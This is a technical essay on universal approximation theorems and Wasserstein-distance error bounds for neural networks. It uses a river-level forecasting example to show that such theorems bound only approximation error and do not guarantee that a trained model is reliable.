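# Universal approximation theorems as guarantees about learned models: what error bounds in Wasserstein distance do and do not imply about reliability

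## What a universal approximation theorem says and what a reliability claim needs

A universal approximation theorem establishes that, for every target function in a stated class and every tolerance, however small, some neural network of a given kind comes within that tolerance of the target. The best-known early versions date from 1989 and concern networks that output numbers. Newer versions cover networks that output probability distributions, with the error measured in Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another.

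A universal approximation theorem does not by itself guarantee the accuracy of a model that somebody has trained. If the theorem gives an error of at most 5 cm for neural networks, it does not follow that a trained network's forecasts are good to 5 cm. Finding the several gaps in that inference requires reading the theorem closely, and its oldest form is the easiest to read.

### The classical theorem

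A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds constants, and applies one fixed function, the activation function, to each of the results. With a single hidden layer of $N$ units and one output, the network computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\beta_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+\theta_j),$$

where $x$ is the list of inputs, $\sigma$ is the activation function, and training adjusts the weights $w_j$ and $\beta_j$ and the constants $\theta_j$. Popular activation functions include the ReLU, which is $\max(0,t)$, and the logistic sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-t})$, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The activation function has to bend somewhere. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, works through the case where it doesn't: with $\sigma(t)=t$ the layers collapse into one, and the network, however deep, computes a straight-line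 function of its inputs.

The theorem also needs a set of inputs and a measure of error. The set must be compact, which in Euclidean space means closed (it contains its edges) and bounded. The cube $[0,1]^5$ is compact, but the real line is not because it is unbounded. The error is the uniform error, which is the largest gap between the network and the target anywhere in the set. A small uniform error is a stronger requirement than a small average error, because a network can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in a small part of the cube.

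*Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for universal approximation. It considers networks with one hidden layer whose activation function is bounded on bounded intervals and continuous except on a negligible set of points. These networks can approximate every continuous function on every compact set to within any positive uniform error if and only if the activation function is not a polynomial.

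Half of the proof takes one line. If $\sigma$ is a polynomial of degree $k$, then so is every term in the sum above (or it has a lower degree), and no number of hidden units will ever produce anything but a polynomial of degree at most $k$. For the other half, suppose that $\sigma$ is smooth and that there is one input. Change the weight $w$ by a small amount $h$, subtract, and divide:

$$\frac{\sigma((w+h)x+\theta)-\sigma(wx+\theta)}{h}.$$

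This is a network with two hidden units. As $h$ shrinks, it approaches the derivative with respect to $w$, which at $w=0$ equals $x\,\sigma'(\theta)$, a multiple of $x$. Doing this $k$ times gives a multiple of $x^k$, and because $\sigma$ is not a polynomial, some choice of $\theta$ makes the multiple nonzero. Networks can therefore approximate every power of $x$, and hence every polynomial. By Weierstrass's theorem, polynomials can approximate every continuous function on a closed interval, so networks can too. The remaining steps extend this result to non-smooth activation functions and to several inputs.

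The output weights in this argument are of size $1/h$, so they grow without bound as the accuracy improves. The argument also uses no data, because it assumes that whoever builds the network already knows the target function. Leshno and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that their paper "does not concern learning". The theorem also depends on its exact conditions. For example, with a sine as activation function and no constants $\theta_j$, every network is an odd function, so none can closely approximate a cosine on $[-1,1]$.

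The 1989 papers had reached the same conclusion for narrower families of activation functions. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, treated continuous activation functions that tend to 0 on one side and to 1 on the other, with targets on the unit cube. His proof is by contradiction, so it doesn't construct the weights, and he wrote that he had "focused only on existence". Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, proved the theorem for bounded, increasing, continuous activation functions and targets on any compact set. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, allowed jumps in both the activation function and the target. For targets with jumps, the guarantee is weaker because the network's error may exceed the tolerance on a set of inputs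 with small probability.

Cybenko has a similar result for yes-or-no decisions, and he noticed the catch. Some network makes the total volume of wrongly classified inputs as small as one likes, but nothing guarantees where those inputs lie. They could be exactly the ones where a mistake costs most. (For a single closed region he could do better, and confine the mistakes to a thin shell around it.)

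### From "some network" to "this network"

Written out in full, the theorem reads: for every compact set $K$, every continuous target $g$ on $K$ and every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, there exist a number of units $N$ and weights such that

$$|f(x)-g(x)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all }x\text{ in }K.$$

The network is chosen after the target and the tolerance are fixed, so it may depend on both. Halving the tolerance may require a different network with more units. Zhao likewise notes that no single width works for all targets.

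A reliability claim is about a particular network $\hat f$ with its current weights, not about whether a suitable network exists. For the claim to hold, $\hat f$ must err by at most $\varepsilon$ on whatever inputs it receives in use, or by more than $\varepsilon$ in at most one case in a hundred. The error is measured against one specific target function that nobody has written down.

Mathematicians call the property in the theorem density. The standard example, which Sutherland (2025) uses in her lecture notes, *Universal Approximation*, is that the fractions are dense in the real numbers, so for every tolerance there is a fraction that close to π. This does not imply that 25/8 is correct to three decimals (it is off by about 0.017), and the only way to find out is to check it. A trained network has to be checked in the same way, because even a network that outputs 2 for every input is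 consistent with the theorem.

The theorem rules out one possible reason for failure. A model that can only draw straight lines cannot fit a curved relationship, no matter how much data or training it gets. The theorem shows that feedforward networks, as a family, do not have this limitation. Hornik and colleagues drew a broader conclusion, that the successes of neural networks up to then were "not just flukes" and reflected a general capability for approximation.

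That conclusion is hard to sustain, because many simple methods are universal too. Polynomials are, by Weierstrass's theorem, and so are sums of sines and cosines, and lookup tables that divide the cube into small enough cells and store one value per cell. Sutherland remarks that one seldom hears that decision trees can do anything, although it is just as true. If universality supported the reliability of a trained network, it would equally support the reliability of a high-degree polynomial forced through noisy measurements, and such polynomials are known to swing wildly between the data points.

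Universality can even count against reliability. Sutherland proves that, for any two compact sets that do not overlap, a universal family contains a function that is large and positive on one and large and negative on the other. Any finite set of points is compact, so the family can fit every possible labelling of the training data, including the wrong ones. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the network has learned the true relationship.

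Little follows from universal approximation theorems alone, according to recent textbooks. Berzal (2026), in *The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, compares the classical theorems and concludes that they do not guarantee efficiency, successful training or good performance on new data. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) write in *Mathematics of Data Science* that universality does little to explain why deep learning works as well as it does.

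### A river, and what it takes to forecast one

Hornik and colleagues listed what could still go wrong in an application once universality was settled: inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a partly random relation between input and target. The last is normal in forecasting. For example, a model might take five measurements today, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and forecast tomorrow's river level, between 0 and 10 metres. Two days with identical measurements can be followed by different river levels, so no function from measurements to levels is correct, and the sensible target is a probability distribution over levels.

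The law of a random quantity is its probability distribution. The conditional law $P_x$ is the distribution of tomorrow's level given that today's measurements are $x$. One common way for a network to output a distribution is to take a random number $z$ as an extra input and return a level. For fixed $x$, the levels returned over repeated draws of $z$ have their own law, called the pushforward of the law of $z$. For instance, if $z$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the network computes $2+2z$, the pushforward is the uniform distribution between 2 m and 4 m, with a density of 0.5 per metre.

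To compare the network's law $Q_x$ with the true law $P_x$ one needs a distance between distributions. Think of each as a pile of sand with total mass 1, and of a plan for carrying the sand from one pile to the other. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the average distance per unit of mass under the best plan:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf\ \mathbb{E}\,|X-Y|,$$

where the infimum (the lowest achievable value) runs over all ways of pairing a draw $X$ from $P$ with a draw $Y$ from $Q$. Say that $P$ puts all its mass at 2 m, and $Q$ puts half at 2 m and half at 4 m. Half the mass stays put and half moves by 2 m, so $W_1=\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 2=1$ m. The variant $W_2$ averages the squared distances and takes the root, which here gives $\sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot 4}\approx 1.41$ m. It penalises long hauls more. Both come in metres, which is a large part of their appeal, but the number alone does not show the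 plan behind it: shifting the entire pile by 1 m also gives $W_1=1$ m.

The river's true law shifts by at most 1 m in $W_1$ per unit change of input, so the map from measurements to laws has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The law's density never exceeds 0.5 per metre, so no 10 cm band of levels holds more than 5% of the probability. Its spread is about 1 m, and the flood wall is 4 m high. Suppose a universal approximation theorem for distributions guarantees, in its strongest form, that there is a network with $W_1(P_x,Q_x)\le 0.05$ m for every $x$ in $[0,1]^5$.

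The 0.05 m is an error in the forecast distribution, not in the river level. Even if the forecast were perfect, with $Q_x=P_x$ everywhere, the level would still vary by about 1 m around its mean, which is twenty times that error. It is therefore wrong to read "accurate to 5 cm" as a prediction of where the water will reach on the flood wall, however well the model is trained.

### Three parts of the error

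Let $R(f)$ be the average $W_1$ distance between the laws that a network $f$ outputs and the true ones, over the inputs that the model meets in use. Write $\hat f$ for the trained network, $f_{\text{fit}}$ for the network of the same size that fits the available data best, and $f_{\text{best}}$ for the one of that size that is closest to the truth. Then, in the three-part version of a split that Zhao describes,

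$$R(\hat f)=\underbrace{R(\hat f)-R(f_{\text{fit}})}_{\text{optimization}}+\underbrace{R(f_{\text{fit}})-R(f_{\text{best}})}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(f_{\text{best}})}_{\text{approximation}}.$$

Approximation error is what remains with the best network of the given size. Estimation error comes from having finite data, which may favour a network other than the best one. Optimization error comes from training that stops short of the best fit. (It can be negative, since a worse fit to the data is sometimes closer to the truth.)

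The theorem bounds only the approximation error. If the distance is at most 0.05 m at every input in the cube, then the average distance is also at most 0.05 m, as long as the inputs stay in the cube and the trained network is at least as large as the theorem requires. Sutherland proves the corresponding step for ordinary numerical outputs, showing that a small uniform error implies a small difference in average loss when the loss changes at most in proportion to changes in the output.

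The theorem does not bound the other two terms, estimation and optimization error. Suppose, for illustration, that a short record of past floods adds 0.30 m and unfinished training adds 0.10 m. The forecasts are then off by up to 0.45 m on average, nine times the advertised figure, even though the theorem still holds. Of the causes of failure that Hornik and colleagues listed, inadequate learning covers estimation and optimization, and too few hidden units covers approximation. They also listed randomness, which does not apply here because the target is now the distribution itself. Their list does not include inputs from outside the compact set, which a record flood is likely to produce.

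Someone who has to decide whether the theorem supports trust in the river model therefore has a good deal to ask:

1. How many units does a network need to reach 0.05 m with five inputs, and does the trained one have that many?
2. When the output is a distribution, what exactly does the bound cover? It might hold at every input or only on average, and for $W_1$ or for some other distance.
3. What does 0.05 m in $W_1$ imply for the probability that the water tops the 4 m wall?
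4. If the model feeds on its own forecasts to look a week or a month ahead, how fast does the error grow?
5. How many days of records would it take to get to 0.05 m by any method?
6. Does training find a network like the one in the theorem, or merely one of the same size?
7. What happens when a measurement leaves the range from 0 to 1?
8. Which tests of the trained network itself could support the claim that the theorem can't?

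## How large a network the bound requires

A quantitative bound is a version of the theorem that also gives a network size for each tolerance. The sizes are easiest to follow for a target whose output is a single number, such as the mean of tomorrow's river level as a function $g$ of the five measurements. The means of two laws differ by at most their $W_1$ distance, so $g$ changes by at most 1 m per unit change of input, just as the law does. (A network that outputs the entire law faces a harder task and needs its own bounds.)

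### From a staircase to a grid

Start with one measurement $x$ between 0 and 1 and a target with Lipschitz constant $L$. Sutherland builds the approximating network by hand. Take $N=\lceil L/\varepsilon\rceil$ hidden units and place thresholds at $b_i=i\varepsilon/L$ for $i=0,\dots,N-1$. Unit $i$ outputs 1 if $x$ has reached $b_i$ and 0 otherwise. The first unit gets the output weight $g(0)$, and each later unit gets $g(b_i)-g(b_{i-1})$, which is the rise of the target since the previous threshold. If $b_k$ is the last threshold that $x$ has reached, the network's output is

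$$g(0)+\big(g(b_1)-g(0)\big)+\dots+\big(g(b_k)-g(b_{k-1})\big)=g(b_k).$$

The network computes a step function that equals the target at every threshold. Since $x$ is at most $\varepsilon/L$ beyond the threshold $b_k$, the error is at most $L\cdot\varepsilon/L=\varepsilon$. With $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this takes 20 steps. Sutherland adds that some targets need fewer, because the network needs no new steps where the target is flat.

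With $d$ inputs, cut every axis into $L/\varepsilon$ intervals. The cube falls into $(L/\varepsilon)^d$ cells, and the network has to store one value for each. For the river's five inputs that is $20^5$, or 3.2 million cells. For a hundred inputs it is $20^{100}$, about $10^{130}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Halving the tolerance multiplies the count by $2^d$, which is 32 for the river. This exponential growth is the curse of dimensionality. (The count measures the distance between two inputs by the largest change in any one measurement. With ordinary straight-line distance, the figure for a hundred inputs rises to about $10^{230}$.)

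The output of a ReLU network cannot jump from one cell's value to the next. In Sutherland's version for $d$ inputs, it changes steeply at the cell walls, where the error can be large, so her bound covers only the average error. Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, bounds the uniform error with "spikes", small peaks that have height 1 at one grid point and fall to 0 at the neighbouring ones. The network multiplies each spike by the target's value at its grid point and adds the results, so its output changes gradually between the points. The network needs one block of units per grid point, so with $W$ weights the error shrinks like $W^{-1/d}$.

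### Could a cleverer network be smaller?

The grid is only one construction, and a better one might exist. We can see how much better it could be by covering the cube with tent-shaped bumps, each 0.05 m high and 0.1 wide, with a slope of 1. Ten fit along each axis, so five inputs allow $10^5$ bumps. Each bump can point up or down independently of the others, and every resulting function has Lipschitz constant 1. A theorem about all targets with Lipschitz constant 1 must therefore hold for every one of these functions.

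Suppose first that the weights depend continuously on the target, so that a tiny change in the target causes only a tiny change in the weights. This holds for the spike network because each of its weights is either fixed or equal to a value of $g$. Let the tents have any height from −0.05 to 0.05 m, with at least one at full height, up or down, and suppose the network has fewer weights than there are tents. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, some landscape and its upside-down copy then get the same weights, and so the same network. The two landscapes are 0.1 m apart at the tip of a full-height tent, so the network is off by at least 0.05 m for at least one of them.

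DeVore and colleagues proved the general form of this result in 1989, and Yarotsky applied it to neural networks in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016). If the weights must vary continuously with the target function, keeping the error below 0.05 m for every target requires at least 100,000 weights for five inputs and $10^{100}$ for 100 inputs.

Without continuity, the lower bound is weaker. Yarotsky observes that if a network architecture can approximate every up-and-down pattern, then thresholding its output can split the tent tips into two groups in every possible way. The largest number of points that an architecture can split like this is its VC dimension, which for ReLU networks with $W$ weights is at most a constant times $W^2$. So $W$ must be at least about the square root of the number of tents. This halves the exponent, but the bound still grows exponentially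 with the number of inputs. With the constant set to one, it gives roughly 300 weights for five inputs and $10^{50}$ for a hundred.

These lower bounds concern the worst target in the class, and the river may be much easier to approximate. But they rule out any theorem guaranteeing that modest networks are enough for all Lipschitz targets in high dimensions.

### Thousands of digits in one weight

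Yarotsky's 2018 paper shows that networks can reach the faster rate, $W^{-2/d}$, by storing a lot of information in each weight. The network first interpolates on a coarse grid of about $W$ cells. The construction then splits each coarse cell into about $W$ fine cells and gives each fine cell a correction from a short list of permitted values. A single weight stores all the corrections for one coarse cell as its successive digits. Given an input, the network finds the coarse cell and decodes that cell's weight digit by digit, layer after layer, until it reaches the right fine cell. $W$ weights can therefore describe about $W^2$ fine cells.

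This is also why the weights depend discontinuously on the target. As the target changes gradually, a correction stays fixed for a while and then jumps to the next permitted value, which changes a digit of the weight. No other code can avoid such jumps, because the Borsuk–Ulam argument applies to every continuous choice of weights. *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2020) notes that the argument covers only the worst case, and that many functions of practical interest might therefore still allow a fast rate with continuous weights.

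The fast rate requires deep networks and high-precision weights. The number of layers has to grow almost in proportion to $W$. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk (2019), in *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks*, also calculate that each weight has to hold about $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$ bits to reach the fastest rate for Lipschitz targets. For the river, that is some 1,800 bits with constants set to one, while a single-precision weight has 24 significant bits. If the number of bits per weight grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the best rate is $W^{-1/d}$ again, so the slower rate is the relevant one for a network that runs on normal hardware.

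### Targets that need fewer units

Smaller networks require assumptions about the target, most commonly smoothness. Yarotsky's 2016 bound assumes that all partial derivatives of the target up to order $n$ are at most 1 in absolute value. A ReLU network can then approximate the target to within $\varepsilon$ using at most $c\,\varepsilon^{-d/n}(\ln(1/\varepsilon)+1)$ weights, where $c$ depends on $d$ and $n$, and its depth grows only like $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

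The construction begins with squaring. Let $t(x)$ rise in a straight line from 0 to 1 and fall back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Three ReLU units can compute it. Applying $t$ to its own output $s$ times gives a sawtooth $t_s$ with $2^{s-1}$ teeth, and

$$x^2\approx x-\sum_{s=1}^{m}\frac{t_s(x)}{4^s},$$

with an error of at most $4^{-(m+1)}$. Each additional layer cuts the error to a quarter, so three sawtooths already give $1/256$. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) fits the whole thing into a network five units wide. Squares give products, because $xy=\tfrac12\big((x+y)^2-x^2-y^2\big)$, and products give polynomials. The final network blends Taylor polynomials of the target around the points of a coarse grid.

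With five bounded derivatives, $\varepsilon^{-d/n}$ is just 20 for the river, and the bound would be about 80 weights if $c$ were 1. But $c$ is not 1, and putting the river's numbers into the proof gives 100,000 grid points with 126 polynomial terms at each, or 12.6 million small subnetworks, which is more than the number of cells in the crude grid. The exponent describes how fast the size grows as the tolerance goes to zero, so it is a poor guide to the size needed at 0.05 m. The smoothness condition can also fail, because a dam that begins to spill at a certain level puts a kink in the relation, and the second derivative does not exist at a kink.

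Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, removed the dimension from the exponent altogether. His condition concerns the target's Fourier transform $\hat g(\omega)$, which gives the strength of each frequency $\omega$ in it:

$$C=\int|\omega|\,|\hat g(\omega)|\,d\omega<\infty.$$

A network with one hidden layer of $n$ S-shaped units then has a mean squared error of at most $(2rC)^2/n$ on a ball of radius $r$. This is because such a target is an average over infinitely many units, and a random sample of $n$ of them estimates that average with a squared error that falls like $1/n$ in any dimension. The unit cube fits in a ball of radius $\sqrt d/2$, so a root-mean-square error of 0.05 m takes $dC^2/0.05^2$ units. That is $2{,}000\,C^2$ units for five inputs and $40{,}000\,C^2$ for a hundred, compared with $10^{130}$ cells.

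The guarantee is weaker than the grid's because it limits only an average error. The bound can also still depend on the dimension $d$ through $C$. Barron warns that $C$ can often grow exponentially with $d$, but he also lists many functions for which it grows only like $\sqrt d$ or $d$. A forum essay, *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, therefore overstates the problem when it describes $C$ as growing exponentially with the number of inputs. A small Lipschitz constant is not enough to make $C$ finite. Having square-integrable derivatives up to a high enough order is enough (order 4 for five inputs, and order 52 for a hundred), but $C$ can still be large.

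Barron's advantage depends on adjusting the weights inside the hidden units. If one fixes $n$ basis functions in advance and fits only their coefficients, the squared error for the worst target in his class falls no faster than $n^{-2/d}$. In *Expressivity of deep neural networks*, Li and Kutyniok cover another approach, which uses Korobov functions, whose mixed derivatives across all inputs at once are bounded. Barron had studied Fourier expansions for a similar class and found that a factor of $(\log n)^{d-1}$ remained, which he thought made the expansions impractical for ten or more inputs.

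The target may also be a composition of functions with few inputs each. Suppose a hundred measurements combine in pairs, the results combine in pairs again, and so on for seven levels, which takes 99 functions of two inputs. If none of them amplifies the errors it receives, each may contribute an error of $0.05/7$, which requires a grid of $140^2=19{,}600$ cells. The total is about 1.9 million cells instead of $10^{130}$. The forum essay argues that real-world functions tend to have this modular structure, and that deep networks suit them for this reason. That is plausible in general, but the saving depends on whether the particular target has this structure.

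The inputs may also fill much less than the cube. If rainfall and snowmelt determine all hundred measurements, the inputs lie on a two-dimensional surface, and only cells that touch it matter. Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, prove a bound that depends on the surface's dimension $d'$. For Lipschitz targets and the average absolute error, the number of weights grows like $\varepsilon^{-2d'}$, so a two-dimensional surface requires about 160,000 weights with constants set to one. They chose a simple proof over the best possible exponent. The bound covers errors only for inputs on the surface.

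### Counting the steps of an algorithm

The main result of Kratsios and colleagues, from June 2026, replaces smoothness with a different measure of difficulty. They compare the square root with a typical path of Brownian motion, a random zigzag. The two are about equally rough by the usual measure of smoothness, so the classical bounds give both a network size of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$. But a short recipe computes the square root, and their theory gives a network size of order $\varepsilon^{-1}$ for it.

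The recipe has to be a circuit, meaning a finite, loop-free diagram of elementary operations. The permitted operations are addition and multiplication and, in some versions of the theorem, also maxima, roots and division. If a circuit computes the target to within $\varepsilon$ on $[-1,1]^d$, some network computes it to within $2\varepsilon$, and the circuit's depth, width and wiring bound the network's size. The proof replaces each operation with a small network and tracks how errors pass from one to the next. A similar but older result holds for Boolean functions. As Sutherland mentions, if a computer can evaluate such a function in time $T$, a network of size about $T^2$ can compute it.

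One example is the length of the shortest route between two towns on a map. With 15 towns and a road between every pair, the inputs are 105 road lengths. If the route length is treated as an arbitrary Lipschitz function of these inputs, the bound requires about $10^{68}$ weights, even at the fast rate. The standard algorithm uses only additions and minima, and can be converted into a network with about 1.7 million weights. Both figures set the constants to one.

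The theorem counts weights and leaves out the precision they need, and this matters. A network with a smooth activation function $\sigma$ can multiply two numbers with a handful of units, by computing

$$\frac{\sigma(\theta+h(x+y))-\sigma(\theta+hx)-\sigma(\theta+hy)+\sigma(\theta)}{h^2\,\sigma''(\theta)},$$

which approaches $xy$ as $h$ shrinks. The number of weights stays the same however accurate the product has to be, while the output weights grow like $1/h^2$. Kratsios and colleagues state openly that their bounds ignore precision, numerical conditioning and training time. In the general version with maxima, the size can also grow exponentially with the depth of the circuit.

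### Holding a bound against an actual network

To judge a trained network, one can first solve the bound for the error at the network's own size. Say the river model has 50,000 weights. With one weight per cell, that is enough for a grid of $8^5$ cells, which guarantees an error of at most $1/8$, or 0.125 m. Guaranteeing 0.05 m this way would take 64 times as many weights. The model is also below the floor of 100,000 weights, so no continuous choice of weights could achieve 0.05 m for every target with Lipschitz constant 1. The Lipschitz condition alone therefore cannot justify the advertised figure, though the model may still be accurate.

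Barron's bound does cover networks of this size. A network of his type with 50,000 weights has about 7,100 hidden units and a root-mean-square error of at most $0.026\,C$, which is below 0.05 m if $C$ is at most 1.9. The bound applies only to networks with a single hidden layer of S-shaped units, so a deep ReLU network with the same number of weights needs a different theorem.

River records cannot establish that $C$ is at most 1.9. Ten thousand ripples in random directions, each a hundredth of a millimetre high and with a frequency of 100, would add up to less than a millimetre at most places, far too little to notice. Yet each contributes its height times its frequency to the integral, so together they would add about 10 to $C$. Data can sometimes refute a bound on $C$ or on high derivatives, but can't confirm it.

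The condition is easiest to check when the target is a program. If the model is meant to imitate a flood simulator, one can count the operations in the simulator's code and apply the circuit bound. The resulting guarantee is about agreement with the simulator. There is no such code for the river, so any bound showing that a network of this size can come within 0.05 m depends on an assumption about the river that needs a physical justification.

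## What the bounds say when the output is a probability distribution

The sizes given so far apply to networks that output a single number. The river model has to output a probability distribution for each set of measurements. Theorems that bound a Wasserstein distance differ in what they cover. Some apply to one fixed distribution, which a network generates from random numbers. Others apply to a map from inputs to conditional distributions, which is what a forecasting model computes. The most recent ones apply to maps whose input is itself a distribution, such as an ensemble of rainfall scenarios.

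### One fixed distribution, generated from noise

The target distribution might be that of a river's level over all the days of a year. A generator is a network that turns a random number $z$, uniform between 0 and 1, into a level. The distribution of the levels it produces, called its pushforward, should match the target. The usual way to build a generator is to replace the target with finitely many points, write down a step function that generates those points, and smooth the steps. *Universal Approximation of Measure-to-Measure Operators by Pushforwards* (Furuya, Nelsen and Cole, 2026) uses this construction inside a more general proof.

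For the river, we can divide the range from 0 to 10 m into 200 cells of 5 cm and move all the probability in each cell to its midpoint. No probability moves more than 2.5 cm, so the $W_1$ distance between the original distribution and the new one is at most 0.025 m. We write $y_1<\dots<y_{200}$ for the midpoints, $p_1,\dots,p_{200}$ for their probabilities, and $s_i=p_1+\dots+p_i$ for the running totals, with $s_0=0$. The function that returns $y_i$ when $z$ lies between $s_{i-1}$ and $s_i$ generates each $y_i$ with probability exactly $p_i$.

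Replacing each jump with a ramp of width $\eta$ centred on it makes the function continuous. For a jump of height $J$, this adds at most $J\eta/4$ to the error. The jumps add up to less than 10 m, so ramps of width 0.01 add at most 0.025 m in total. Each ramp takes two ReLU units. A network with about 400 hidden units, much smaller than the grids for five inputs, can therefore generate any distribution between 0 and 10 m to within 0.05 m.

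The same construction works for several outputs, still with one random number, because the network's output can move from point to point as $z$ goes from 0 to 1. But the number of points grows exponentially with the number of outputs. Two river gauges need $200^2=40{,}000$ points and ten need about $10^{23}$. The ramps also have to get narrower. If the target lies within distance $R$ of the origin and every part of it is within $h$ of one of the $N$ points, Furuya and colleagues' bound on the $W_1$ error is $h+4RN\eta$, so $\eta$ must shrink like $1/N$ and the network's slopes must grow accordingly.

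A generator can meet its error bound and still produce levels that never occur. Suppose a sluice gate upstream is open on half of all days. The level is uniformly distributed between 2 and 3 m when the gate is shut, and between 4 and 5 m when it is open. This distribution has a density of 0.5 per metre and a standard deviation of 1.04 m, so it fits the description of the river. The network's output is continuous in $z$, so it must cross the gap between 3 and 4 m. If it crosses on a ramp of width 0.2 in $z$, the $W_1$ error is exactly 0.05 m, and one draw in seven lands in the gap.

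More importantly, a theorem about approximating one fixed distribution doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. A network that ignores the measurements and returns the year-round distribution of the level every day has zero error by this standard. Applying the theorem to the joint distribution of measurements and level doesn't solve the problem. Although the joint distribution determines the conditional distributions, two joint distributions can be close while their conditional distributions are far apart.

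For example, suppose the gate opens at random, so that the two-humped law holds whatever the measurements are. Suppose also that the range of the first measurement is divided into 100 strips of width 0.01, and that the network returns levels between 2 and 3 m in odd strips and between 4 and 5 m in even ones. Turning one joint distribution into the other requires moving half of the probability to a neighbouring strip, 0.01 away, so the joint distance is at most 0.005 if the measurements are uniformly distributed. Yet at every input the network's law is 1 m away from the true one. A ReLU network can approximate this behaviour arbitrarily closely, with steep ramps between the strips. A bound on the joint distance therefore supports a forecast only if there is also a limit on how fast the network's law can change with the measurements.

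### A law for every input

Kratsios (2023), in *Universal Regular Conditional Distributions*, treats the forecasting problem directly. His model outputs a mixture of fixed laws, and only the proportions depend on the input:

$$\hat T(x)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_n(x)\,\hat\mu_n,\qquad \hat\mu_n=\sum_{q=1}^{Q}v_{n,q}\,\delta_{y_{n,q}}.$$

Here $\delta_y$ is the point mass at $y$, the law that puts all its probability there. Each $\hat\mu_n$ is a discrete law with $Q$ points $y_{n,q}$ and probabilities $v_{n,q}$. A feedforward network maps the input $x$ to $N$ numbers $u_1,\dots,u_N$, and the softmax function converts these to positive weights $w_n=e^{u_n}/\sum_k e^{u_k}$ that add up to 1. For instance, with one law for dry weather and one for wet, the network might map a set of measurements to a mixture of 70% of the dry law and 30% of the wet one.

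Kratsios calls the model a probabilistic transformer, after a simplified version of attention, the mechanism transformers use to compute weighted averages. If every $\hat\mu_n$ is a point mass, the mean of the output is a weighted average of those points. The model does not have the exchange between tokens that people usually associate with transformers.

His main theorem covers every continuous map from a compact set of inputs to laws with a finite mean. (The inputs need not be lists of numbers, as long as some continuous encoding turns different inputs into different lists.) For every quantization error $\varepsilon_Q>0$ and every approximation error $\varepsilon_A$ between 0 and 1, some model of this kind satisfies

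$$\max_x W_1\big(P_x,\hat T(x)\big)<\varepsilon_Q+\varepsilon_A.$$

The quantization error arises because the model has only finitely many laws, each with finitely many points. The approximation error arises because the network computes the proportions imperfectly.

The proof first chooses $N$ of the true laws such that every $P_x$ is within $\varepsilon_Q/2$ of one of them. It then replaces each chosen law with $Q$ points, which adds an error of at most $\varepsilon_Q/2$. Picking the nearest law for each input would make the output jump, and a continuous network can't reproduce jumps. Kratsios therefore shows that the proportions of a nearly optimal mixture can vary continuously with the input. On a cube, for example, one can blend the laws at the surrounding grid points for each input between them. A mixture of laws close to $P_x$ is also close to $P_x$, because its distance from $P_x$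 is at most the weighted average of theirs. A softmax never outputs exactly 0, so the proof also shifts all proportions slightly towards equal shares before approximating their logarithms with a feedforward network.

If the law satisfies the Hölder condition $W_1(P_x,P_{x'})\le L|x-x'|^\beta$, which is the Lipschitz condition when $\beta=1$, then the number of laws $N$ grows like $\varepsilon_Q^{-d/\beta}$. For the river, with five inputs, $\beta=1$ and $\varepsilon_Q=0.05$, that is $20^5$, or 3.2 million laws, the same count as for the crude grid. With $\beta=\tfrac12$ it would be $20^{10}$, about $10^{13}$. These figures assign the entire tolerance to quantization. If it is split evenly, with 0.025 m for each error, the case $\beta=1$ needs $40^5$, or 102 million laws.

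Each law has up to 200 points, as in the generator, and each point has a position and a probability. For 3.2 million laws, that is up to 1.28 billion numbers, not counting the network that computes the proportions. The depth of that network also grows with $N$, and the proof involves a constant that depends on the chosen laws. Finding the proportions requires working backwards from a mixture, which becomes unstable when the laws are nearly alike, as neighbouring laws in a fine covering are. Kratsios gives no value for the constant, so the theorem does not give a total size for the river model.

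The same architecture can be used far more efficiently for a single gauge. Let $Q=1$ and let the $\hat\mu_n$ be 200 point masses, spaced 5 cm apart. Mixtures of these come within 0.025 m of every law between 0 and 10 m, so $N=200$ suffices, and the output is a histogram. The count of $20^5$ is therefore partly an artefact of the proof method, which relies on individual laws that resemble $P_x$.

The difficulty remains with a histogram, because the network now has to compute 200 probabilities, each a function of five measurements. The floor of 100,000 continuously chosen weights for single-number targets still applies. If $g$ is any function with Lipschitz constant 1, sliding the two-humped law up or down by $g(x)$ gives a law that meets the river's conditions and has mean $3.5+g(x)$. A model that could come within 0.05 m of any such law could therefore also bring its mean within 0.05 m of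 any such $3.5+g(x)$, which is the task the floor applies to.

The number of points, $Q$, also grows with the number of outputs. A point can represent only the outputs within some distance $\varepsilon$ of it, and in $D$ dimensions that region has a volume proportional to $\varepsilon^D$, so the number of points must grow like $\varepsilon^{-D}$. Kratsios's theorem for laws on a bounded set gives this rate, but his worked example for Hölder targets has $\varepsilon^{-1/D}$, which looks like an inverted exponent. The two rates agree for one output. For ten gauges scaled to a unit range, with a tolerance of 0.05 and constants set to one, the theorem's rate gives $20^{10}$ points, while the example's rate gives $20^{1/10}\approx1.3$, which is too few to represent a ten-dimensional law.

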